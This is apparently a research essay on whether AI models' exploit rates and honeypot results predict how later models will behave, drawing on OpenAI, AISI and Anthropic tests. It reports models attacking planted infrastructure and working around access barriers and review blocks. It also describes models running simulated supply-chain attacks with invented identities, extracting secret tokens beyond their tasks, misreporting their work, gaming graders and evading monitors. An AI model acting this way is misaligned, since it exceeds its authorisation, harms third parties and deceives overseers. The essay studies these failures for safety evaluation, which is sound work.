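Early testing can still be useful. *Context disaster* compares testing with drawing from a barrel. The draws give a statistical guarantee only about that barrel, but they can also be informative about a similar barrel. The disagreement is about how similar a successor with new options is to the tested model.

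The July incidents are some evidence against a treacherous turn in current models. The agents tried strategies that failed instead of waiting until they were likely to succeed, and OpenAI found that they wrote very openly in their reasoning about deceiving the grader. Models this bad at waiting for a good chance will often reveal a bad disposition, which makes a clean record more informative than Bostrom's argument would allow. But judging one's chances is a skill, and a successor that was better at it would make fewer attempts that were likely to fail, so its clean record would be weaker evidence of a good disposition.

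### Is the restraint general?

Bostrom's agent compares what it would gain by cooperating and by defecting. A language model might have learned a simpler rule, such as not using routes its users wouldn't want. If it declines exploits regardless of their chance of success, a higher chance won't change its behaviour, and all four gates could open without harm.

Testers can investigate what keeps an agent from using an exploit by varying one condition at a time. They might tell the agent in half the runs that a reviewer reads every log, and in the other half that nobody keeps logs. If the exploit rate is 1 percent in both halves, the risk of detection probably isn't what restrains the agent. If the rate rises from 1 to 30 percent when nobody keeps logs, the agent was holding back because it might be caught, and a successor that hides its tracks better will probably cheat more. Testers can also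 make the exploit easier to carry out by supplying a working script. An exploit rate that stays flat as the chance of success rises from 20 to 95 percent is much better evidence about a successor than a rate of zero at one setting.

The agent has to believe what the testers tell it, though. The ExploitGym agents relied on a published paper and were wrong about how the scorer worked. Testers also can't supply a strategy that nobody has thought of yet.

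OpenAI's follow-up experiments suggest that a model's dispositions can change a great deal while its abilities stay the same. OpenAI built a new test of how likely a model is to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary results, that likelihood could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but it also means that the restraint depended heavily on instructions, which a successor might follow less reliably or not receive.

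### Do abler models need exploits less?

A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the instructions required. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge benchmark, had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but no model's gap reached zero.

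Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but honest attempts can also produce it. One agent clearly exploited the tests by writing a 2,900-line program that memorised their inputs. A weaker model that builds each feature properly but fails to make them work together also gets a large gap. The trend may therefore show mostly that stronger models write better code, and only partly that they cheat less.

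The advantage also disappears on tasks that the stronger model still can't do. If honest work yields no reward, the threshold in the example falls from 40 to 33 percent. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned.

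Users tend to give stronger models harder work, which may cancel some of the benefit. In *SpecBench*, the smallest gap among the worst tenth of runs was about 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A developer who moves to a stronger model and gives it programs ten times as long could end up with a larger gap.

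## What did GPT-6 Astra's zero say about other tests and later models?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model had never attacked a planted honeypot that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in most runs. Over the next three months, results came out for other tests of Astra, for two weaker models of the same generation, and for later Astra models. We can therefore check which predictions based on that zero would have been right.

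### How the honeypot worked

OpenAI adapted some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. In each problem, the agent has to obtain a flag by attacking one permitted target. OpenAI placed a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the agent had no permission to attack. One hiding place was an internal registry of Python packages with a flaw in how it refreshed login tokens. An agent could use the flaw to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's, open confidential evaluation files and take the flag. OpenAI says the effort this takes is comparable to that of some of the easier ExploitGym problems.

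At maximum reasoning effort and without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never attacked it, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3 percent of runs and had an easier route to a flag available.

OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2 percent of honeypot cases. This implies more than 400 runs, because a single run can round to 0.2 percent only if the total is above 400. By the rule of three, 400 independent runs without an attack put an upper bound of 0.75 percent on the attack rate, at 95 percent confidence. But OpenAI planted only two services. Even if those two were a random sample of the services Astra might attack, which they weren't, the upper bound on the share it would attack would be 78 percent, since 0.22² is about 0.05.

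A lack of skill is unlikely to explain Astra's zero. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets in another OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model also built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In a separate test of monitoring, Astra did exploit a honeypot, and a monitor that read both its reasoning and actions caught it every time. OpenAI designs such tests to push models into evading the monitor, so they are evidence of ability rather than inclination.

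It is less clear in how many runs Astra knew of the flaw and declined to exploit it. OpenAI reports how often the models found the message board in its browsing test, but for the honeypot it reports only attacks and legitimate solutions. Astra may often have left the registry alone without learning that it was vulnerable. That can be a kind of restraint too, because an agent that doesn't probe services outside its task will rarely find their flaws. But a successor might learn of a flaw without probing, for instance from a document or another agent, and would then need to refrain from exploiting it.

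A week after the launch, OpenAI said it had developed the test after the Hugging Face incident and had not built honeypot training environments to target the test or reproduce the incident. It said Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks, and that it wanted to see if that learning would carry over. The honeypot is therefore close to a held-out exploit family, though how close depends on whether any of the penalised actions resembled an attack on a package registry.

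OpenAI added that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings", a caution its own results already supported.

### Barriers that Astra still got around

OpenAI built two other tests after Astra's training finished, so Astra can't have trained on them. One concerns Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding software in which a second model checks certain risky commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. Each run starts just after Auto-review has rejected a command and told the agent not to try anything substantively similar. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weakness in Auto-review's setup. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5 percent of runs at maximum effort and Astra in none.

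Nearly all of Sol's failures were retries. It exploited a weakness in the set-up in only 0.3 percent of runs, so Astra had little room to improve on that. Ruling out a rate of 0.3 percent would take about 1,000 runs without an exploit. Astra's zero is therefore better evidence that it accepts a refusal than that it resists exploits.

The other test, Respecting Warnings, uses ordinary barriers in the work environment itself, such as an "access denied" error or a content restriction. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs. Astra did much better, but it still looked for a way around in 19 percent of runs, even though it had never touched the honeypot.

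Perhaps Astra distinguishes between serious and trivial violations. OpenAI notes that Respecting Warnings mostly covers low-stakes situations, and a model could refuse to break into a server but still look for another way to open a file. OpenAI's workplace tests, where agents use email, browsers and sales software, partly support this explanation. Without an explicit policy on when to ask for confirmation, Astra took no destructive actions, while Sol took one in 2.9 percent of cases. But Astra still made unauthorised transactions, which are not trivial violations, in 6.8 percent of cases, down from 38 percent for Sol.

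Astra did better than Sol on each of these tests, as someone could have predicted from the honeypot. Someone who also predicted that Astra's failure rates would be close to zero would have been right about Auto-review but wrong about warnings and transactions.

### Two weaker models with the same zero

On 22 September OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable models in the same generation as Astra. It also reran slightly revised versions of several tests. The table gives the revised figures for the honeypot and Auto-review. The message-board figures include only runs in which the model found the board.

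| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the honeypot | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tried to get past Auto-review | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Followed unauthorised instructions on the message board | 52% | 11% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning | 64% | modest reduction | 19% |

OpenAI found no clear improvement in GPT-6 Sol's cybersecurity skills over GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet attacks on the honeypot fell from 59.6 percent to none. Such a drop therefore does not require a large gain in skill, and changes in training probably account for most of it. This is encouraging because it suggests that a developer can suppress this behaviour without waiting for a better model, although later training could also reverse the change.

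GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had identical results on the honeypot, but GPT-6 Sol followed the message board's instructions in about one run in nine and was only modestly better than its predecessor at respecting warnings. With the honeypot alone, a tester would have seen the two as equally restrained.

The older generation also shows how ability can affect an exploit rate. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the honeypot in 19.7 percent of runs and succeeded in 9.9 percent, so about half its attempts worked. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 53 percent of runs, and nearly nine in ten of its attempts worked. Luna may have been more restrained, or may have recognised fewer opportunities it could use. Either way, its lower rate would have been a poor predictor of the stronger model's rate.

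### AISI's supply-chain simulation

The most serious challenge to seeing Astra's zero as reassuring came from outside OpenAI. AISI tested Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. It based the test on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects, as Mythos 5 did in July.

Like the honeypot test, AISI's simulation gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge, a history of failed attempts and a possible route outside the permitted targets. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models wrote the responses to everything Astra did, so neither the targets nor the internet access was real.

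When the rules didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. In some runs it first made legitimate contributions to win their trust. When AISI changed the rules to disallow internet access more explicitly, Astra took malicious out-of-scope actions in 2 of 500 runs.

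Chance can't explain the gap between the 12 percent and the honeypot's zero. At the honeypot's upper bound of 0.75 percent, we would expect about four such runs in 499. The lack of an explicit rule in AISI's test doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the honeypot test also relied on the model to understand an unstated limit. The tests differed in the type of opportunity they offered. OpenAI planted a flaw in a nearby service, while in AISI's test Astra had to devise a long plan and carry it out against people on the simulated internet. Astra's restraint towards the registry evidently didn't extend to every out-of-scope target.

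AISI examined a subset of runs and found that Astra considered the scope of its task in every one. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of these, its reasoning showed that it knew the replies were automated. Astra seems willing to proceed when nobody says no, more than indifferent to the rules. This fits OpenAI's account of its coding agents, which attributes most of their misbehaviour to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

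Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior, so it cautions that the 12 percent may be weaker evidence about real settings. But AISI notes that other developers' models have wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking out-of-scope actions, so Astra might make the same mistake with real targets.

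A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack because nobody can get hurt, so recognising a test can raise a model's measured exploit rate as well as lower it. Someone who dismisses the honeypot result because Astra recognised the test, but takes AISI's result at face value, needs a reason for treating them differently.

In a separate post on 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

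The system card's 12 percent and the later 29.2 percent both describe versions of Astra from before its release, so the increase doesn't mean that Astra became worse. AISI must have changed either the simulation or what it counted. The later figure is for completed attacks, which sounds like a stricter standard and would have lowered the rate, so a different mix of scenarios or instructions is the more likely explanation. The most useful comparison is between the two models in the later results, since AISI presumably tested them in the same way.

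Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of its runs and Astra in none, but in this simulation Astra completed a supply-chain attack more than four times as often as Sol. Anyone who used the honeypot results to decide which model to trust with a hard security task would have chosen Astra, the worse of the two in this simulation.

Sol's lower rate may partly reflect its weaker skills. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest test of hacking skill, a simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. A supply-chain attack takes many steps and some skill at deception, so Sol may have tried one and failed, or not identified it as an option. If so, Astra could be less inclined than Sol to take any given exploit and still complete more of the difficult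 ones.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, the first successor in the Astra line. It had planned to do so in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

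OpenAI had published Astra's zero less than a month earlier, and the problem was in the same area that the honeypot covers. Anyone who had assumed that the next Astra would also stay within its scope, and had skipped the tests, would have released a model that OpenAI itself considered unfit. But OpenAI's statement doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have raised its standard after the summer's incidents, or the new model may have handled planted flaws well and failed at something closer to AISI's scenario. The case is therefore stronger evidence that each successor should be tested than that restraint had disappeared.

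OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. In a system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that both performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those of agents doing work. Both were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports, as we might have expected from one of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems. OpenAI also found a drop in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and adjusted both models in response.

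Because this summary uses the word "most", either a second zero on the honeypot or a few attacks would fit it. OpenAI has kept using the honeypot since September, including in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Repeated zeros will become weaker evidence as OpenAI trains each new model knowing how the last one did. GPT-6.2 Astra's result of 0.8 percent on Gray Swan's tracker is more independent evidence, although it covers different exploits.

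The forecast that a later Astra would behave much like GPT-6 Astra therefore turned out roughly right for GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's own tests. But OpenAI chooses which models to release, and that affects how much we can learn from them. Suppose a developer trains ten successors, five of which keep their predecessor's restraint, and releases only those five. Anyone looking at the released models would conclude that restraint always persists, when it persisted in only half of the successors. We know about GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI disclosed that it had held the model back. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-6.2 Astra specifically to fix its predecessor's faults, in which case its good results reflect that training as well as restraint carried over from earlier models.

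Mowshowitz is less reassured by the similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve and the challenges to grow, so he thinks a model that only matches its predecessor is falling behind. His argument is partly persuasive, because OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and found it better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of the same disposition. GPT-6.2 Astra is also more capable, and solved AISI's hardest network in all 12 attempts, so it has more strategies available. Mowshowitz also calls it safe to assume that, without a change of course, future Astras will always know when they are in a test, but an increase in awareness between two models isn't enough to establish that.

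### A real improvement or a narrow repair?

OpenAI thinks Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and that the improvement generalises to some extent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits changes throughout training, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of behaviour during reinforcement learning. The best support for this view is that Astra did better on many different tests. At maximum effort, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, and was ten times as likely to fail to admit that a search tool was missing. These failures have little to do with hacking. OpenAI built the Auto-review and warnings tests only after training, so practice on those tests can't explain Astra's gains there.

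*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, is more sceptical. It argues that the honeypot is contrived and easy to recognise, and that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. It also argues that Astra improved most in situations resembling the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI had the strongest reason to fix things, and much less in realistic work. On this view, OpenAI suppressed the failures it had noticed without changing what caused them. The post adds that OpenAI released the two models less than two months apart, which it argues left little time to change training deeply.

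The argument that Astra declined the exploits because it recognised the tests is somewhat persuasive, but the post's figures limit it. By the post's reading of OpenAI's charts, Astra's reasoning suggested that oversight was shaping its behaviour in only 3.4 percent of the runs without an attack. Those runs can't account for the zero by themselves, so Astra would have to have recognised many more tests without mentioning it. That is possible, particularly for a model with so much control over its written reasoning, but it is very hard to check.

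The improvements are also less consistent than the post suggests. It describes a two- to threefold improvement in realistic work environments. That is correct when the model has OpenAI's confirmation policy, with which the overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 8 to 3 percent. Without the policy, the rate fell more than fivefold, from 18.8 to 3.4 percent. The post also gives Sol's rate of falsifying data in Apollo's test as 0.36 percent, but the system card reports 36 percent. With the correct figure, one of Astra's largest improvements was in a simulated research task unrelated to Hugging Face, although Apollo warned against drawing strong conclusions from Astra's low rates.

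AISI's later results support the sceptics more strongly than this argument does. Supply-chain attacks closely resemble what happened at Hugging Face, and Astra carried them out more often than Sol did. This is what we would expect from Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy if training had made planted infrastructure unattractive but left the drive to finish the task intact. In OpenAI's favour, Astra carried out almost none of these attacks once AISI stated the limit clearly. A model that merely looked for the nearest gap in the rules would have had less reason to stop, since the simulation had many gaps.

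Both interpretations can be partly right. Training may have made Astra much less likely to take most exploits but still willing to take ambitious ones when the rules are vague. Even a real improvement can be fragile, as Beigi and colleagues found when the flawed rewards returned.

We can't settle this by comparing Sol with Astra, because OpenAI changed the pre-training data, the rewards and the model's abilities together. GPT-6 Sol helps us interpret the honeypot result, since its hacking skills were about the same as its predecessor's, but it doesn't show which training change mattered. Among later models, GPT-6.2 Astra may have had fewer chances to learn exploits that use the internet, because OpenAI paused training in September and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

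OpenAI could separate these causes by training two copies of one model in the same way, except for penalising unauthorised actions in only one, and testing both on the honeypot and AISI's simulation. If the penalties reduced attacks in both tests, the restraint learned from them would be fairly general. If they reduced attacks only on the honeypot, Astra's zero would mainly reflect what OpenAI had chosen to penalise, and a successor would need new penalties for each new kind of attack it became able to carry out.

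## Do exploit rates across model generations support a forecast for the next one?

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the exploit rate fell on OpenAI's honeypot and rose in AISI's simulation, so a forecast based on those two models depends on the choice of test. A steady decline over four generations would look like better evidence that the fifth will take fewer exploits, but this assumes that the rates measure the same thing each time and that whatever lowered them will still affect the next model.

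### What has to stay the same

To compare generations fairly, testers need to give every model the same tasks, tools, prompts, reasoning effort and number of attempts, and score every run the same way. Old scores are therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the older models. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack rate went from 55.4 to 59.6 percent when OpenAI reran it on a slightly revised honeypot in September 2026. OpenAI warns that safety scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing.

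Some of these conditions are hard to hold fixed even within one experiment. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied reasoning effort by giving Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,480 tokens of reasoning at the low setting and 16,000 at the high one. For OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro, they used the developers' own "low" and "high" settings, which may produce quite different amounts of reasoning.

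OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding work is closer to a matched comparison. For each of 54,218 past tasks, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the final turn and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each write that turn. A monitor then checked these turns for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's.

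If we treat the flags as independent, the true reduction probably lies between 30 and 69 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks, including those for reward hacking. But the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Someone who extrapolated only from the total would predict a further fall and miss the rise in flags for credential searches.

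Astra's simulated sessions don't perfectly match real ones. When another model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The conversations also came from work with earlier models. In real use, people might have given Astra harder tasks, and Astra might have run into different difficulties.

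Even when two models take the same test, the more capable one gets stuck less often and so has fewer occasions to cheat. Suppose an older agent solves a set of coding tasks honestly in 30 percent of runs and its successor does so in 80 percent, and each cheats in half of the runs where it gets stuck. The older agent's exploit rate is 35 percent and the successor's is 10 percent, although the successor is just as willing to cheat when stuck. If users then give the successor tasks so hard that it solves only 30 percent of them honestly, its exploit rate will also be 35 percent.

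Models' ability to solve tasks honestly often improves most in the areas where testers look for exploits. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest improvements over Opus 4.8 included agentic coding and computer use. A tester could compensate for these gains by choosing tasks that each model solves equally often, but the models would then get different tasks, and the harder ones may offer different exploits. It is better to report results on identical tasks as well, since they show how the models differ on today's work. Tasks matched to each model's success rate are closer to what happens when people give a better model harder work.

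### What the published series show

*EvilGenie*, the programming benchmark with editable test files, includes one of the longer series of exploit rates. In a May 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues ran ten models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5.5, in the same agent software on 154 hard problems. They found no significant trend in the exploit rate over time across all ten models. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell with each advance in capability, starting from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated unusually often.

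Gabor and colleagues also found that models generally cheated less when they solved more problems. The researchers therefore can't rule out that cheating has moved to harder tasks instead of declining, as in the invented example of the two agents.

Their own results give this worry some support. Nine of the problems are ambiguous, mostly because the tests reject answers that the problem statement allows, and some of these are almost impossible to pass without cheating. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, wrote the expected answers into its code in 0.7 percent of the 145 ordinary problems, but in four of the nine ambiguous ones. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate. Still, the agent's very low exploit rate on solvable tasks didn't mean it would avoid exploits when it had no good way to pass.

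All five frontier models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated, including three successive OpenAI models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin reports 475 runs per model, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the three models may well have cheated equally often.

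A flat rate can hide changes in what the models do. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the internet for solutions more than the other models did, according to The Decoder. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, since a more capable model may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. AISI's monitor may also miss some cheating, so the published rates are lower bounds. If a monitor catches 90 percent of one model's cheating and 45 percent of its successor's, the measured rate will halve even if both cheat equally often.

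Most of the available comparisons of Claude models are between just two models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for that model and Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks with no honest solution. The last row of the table is from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% | −17% |
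| The same, with a prompt against hacking | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% | −47% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% | −45% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% | −88% |
| Tracker's reward-hacking scenarios | Opus 5: 14.1% | Opus 5.5: 4.1% | −71% |

All five comparisons show a decline, which is good evidence that recent Claude models cheat less on tests like these. They are much weaker evidence of how fast the rate is falling. For the same two models, the drop ranges from 17 to 88 percent depending on the task and prompt. If each rate fell by the same proportion again, the next model would cheat on 31 percent of the impossible coding tasks when given no warning, and on less than half a percent of the computer-use tasks when given a warning.

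Exploit rates from different tests can't be combined into a longer series. Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks and Opus 4.6 hacked 45 percent of Anthropic's impossible tasks, but Anthropic found similarly low overall rates of misaligned behaviour in the two models, with some increases in Opus 4.6.

### Training can push the rate either way

Knowing what changed earlier exploit rates helps in forecasting the next one. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. But a series of released models can't show which details matter.

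Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked at this more directly by comparing open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. Their eight settings include tasks other than coding. In one, a customer service agent can protect its rating by sending the feedback link mainly to friendly customers. In another, an agent short of its sales quota can meet it by logging invalid sales.

The exploit rate rose in all four pairs of models, by between 32 and 170 percent, so a model that had cheated in 10 percent of runs would now cheat in 13 to 27 percent. The average rise was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the reinforcement learning used coding tasks. The smallest rise was in an OLMo model whose "before" version had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained by reinforcement learning. That version may have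 picked up some of the tendency to cheat from those examples, as small models did when Khalifa and colleagues trained them on solutions that included a few cheats.

This is stronger evidence about causes than a series of releases, although the models also became more able to carry out exploits, particularly in the data-entry task. It suggests that a successor with more reinforcement learning on reasoning will cheat more unless its developer counteracts this. The falling rates for Claude models suggest that developers can. Past exploit rates don't show whether the reinforcement learning or the developer's countermeasures will have the larger effect in the next model.

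More reasoning when a model is used has a weaker and less regular effect on cheating. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, with reasoning switched off, although extrapolating from their rates at high and low effort would have predicted that they cheated least.

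### A forecast that fails without warning

Suppose a developer tests four generations of a model on the same suite of known exploits and measures exploit rates of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 percent. The rate has halved with each generation, so extrapolating that trend gives a forecast of 1.25 percent for the fifth.

Generation five takes the known exploits in 1.25 percent of runs, exactly as forecast. But it is the first generation able to alter the grading service's records remotely, and it does this in 15 percent of runs. If the two kinds of exploit occur independently, the share of runs with at least one is 1 − (0.9875 × 0.85), or about 16 percent, which is about thirteen times the forecast.

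Measuring the first four generations more precisely would not have improved the forecast. None of them could alter the records, so their rates would have been 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 percent whether or not a new exploit was about to become available. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore 1. A forecaster who initially gave generation five a 30 percent chance of gaining such an exploit should still put it at 30 percent after seeing the four rates. The forecast for the overall rate should then average 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 16, or nearly 6 percent.

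The halving could mean that the models are becoming less inclined to use exploits in general, which would make generation five less likely to use the new exploit too. But training against only the exploits in the suite could have produced the same four rates. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the models on a family of exploits held out of training.

A log of failed attempts could also have given some warning. If generation four had tried to alter the records in 5 percent of runs and failed every time, the log would have shown that this generation was already willing to alter them.

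### How little a few points can show

Another weakness of real series is that they are very short. For example, a straight line through the rates of the three OpenAI models in AISI's tests gives a forecast of about 11 percent for the next model. By the usual formula, the 95 percent prediction interval runs from zero to about 49 percent. If the forecaster instead assumes that the rate is flat and only varies around an average, the interval shrinks to roughly 6 to 20 percent, but most of the added precision comes from that assumption rather than the data.

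The uncertainty remains despite the 1,425 runs behind those rates, because a claim about the next model has a sample size of three. Published comparisons often leave out uncertainty intervals. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

As exploit rates approach zero, the tests also become worse at detecting further change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 percent, a tester needs about 200 independent runs of each model. Detecting a fall from 1.25 to 0.625 percent takes about 3,700 runs of each. Capability benchmarks have a similar problem at the top of the scale. The same survey reports a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning that the best models' scores had become hard to tell apart.

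The trend in exploit rates also partly reflects what developers chose to fix. Developers train against the exploits that tests reveal, so a high rate is likely to fall on the next test, but this training may not reduce exploits elsewhere. A low rate gets less attention, and a change made to improve some other skill could raise it again.

Later models may also have trained on the tests. Anyone can obtain the problems behind *EvilGenie*, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues released their whole suite. If a developer reuses the same test to keep results comparable, each new generation is more likely to have trained on it.

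Trends in language model performance have also reversed with scale before. In 2022 researchers ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. When other researchers tested a still larger model, performance on several of the winning tasks rose instead of falling further. Those tasks didn't test for exploits, but the results show that a trend can reverse just beyond the largest model in the data.

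### Forecasts that researchers checked

The case for forecasting can rest on evidence other than extrapolated trends, because some researchers have written down predictions about model behaviour and compared them with the results.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and used the counts to predict its rate in real use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the actual rates, although by then OpenAI had released the model and they had updated their method.

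When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For the types that OpenAI's conventional tests also covered, it got 12 of 13 directions right, while those tests got 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of 20 types than a forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, but it was no more accurate overall.

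That is fairly good news for forecasters, because the no-change forecast needs only the previous model's record. Over a step as small as GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, that record was about as informative overall as testing the new model, largely because many rates barely changed. But among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than the no-change forecast for eight.

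The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

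Calculator hacking is also a real example of a new exploit like the one in generation five. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no trend in earlier models' behaviour could have predicted it. The simulation would have found it before release, but only by running GPT-5.1 itself, so the method can't test a successor that doesn't exist yet. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to step changes in models' affordances.

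*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) comes closer to this by predicting what training will do to a model. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems and used a second language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers wanted to know which of these flaws the model would learn to exploit first.

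Their prediction uses exposure, which they define as the number of rewards a worthless answer should earn per step at the start of training. It equals the number of responses per step, times how often the model gives that answer, times how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model gives worthless answer A in 4 percent of responses and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, while the model gives worthless answer B in 1 percent and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time. With 256 responses per step, as in the study, A earns about 6.1 rewards per step and B about 2.3. The model should therefore learn to exploit A first, even though the judge accepts B at a higher rate.

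The small model rarely gave such answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues planted 14 known patterns in its earlier training, in varying amounts. It then exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs, each time starting with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs, and the one the model produced most often came first in only two. The researchers then recorded predictions for ten more runs and got nine right, including roughly when the exploitation would begin.

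This is impressive for a forecast of which exploit will appear. It suggests that a developer could estimate how often the current model tries each known exploit and how often the graders in the next round of training would reward it, rather than rely on past exploit rates. An accurate grader isn't necessarily a safe one. On hard problems in the study, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run, because the planted patterns fooled the more accurate judge more easily.

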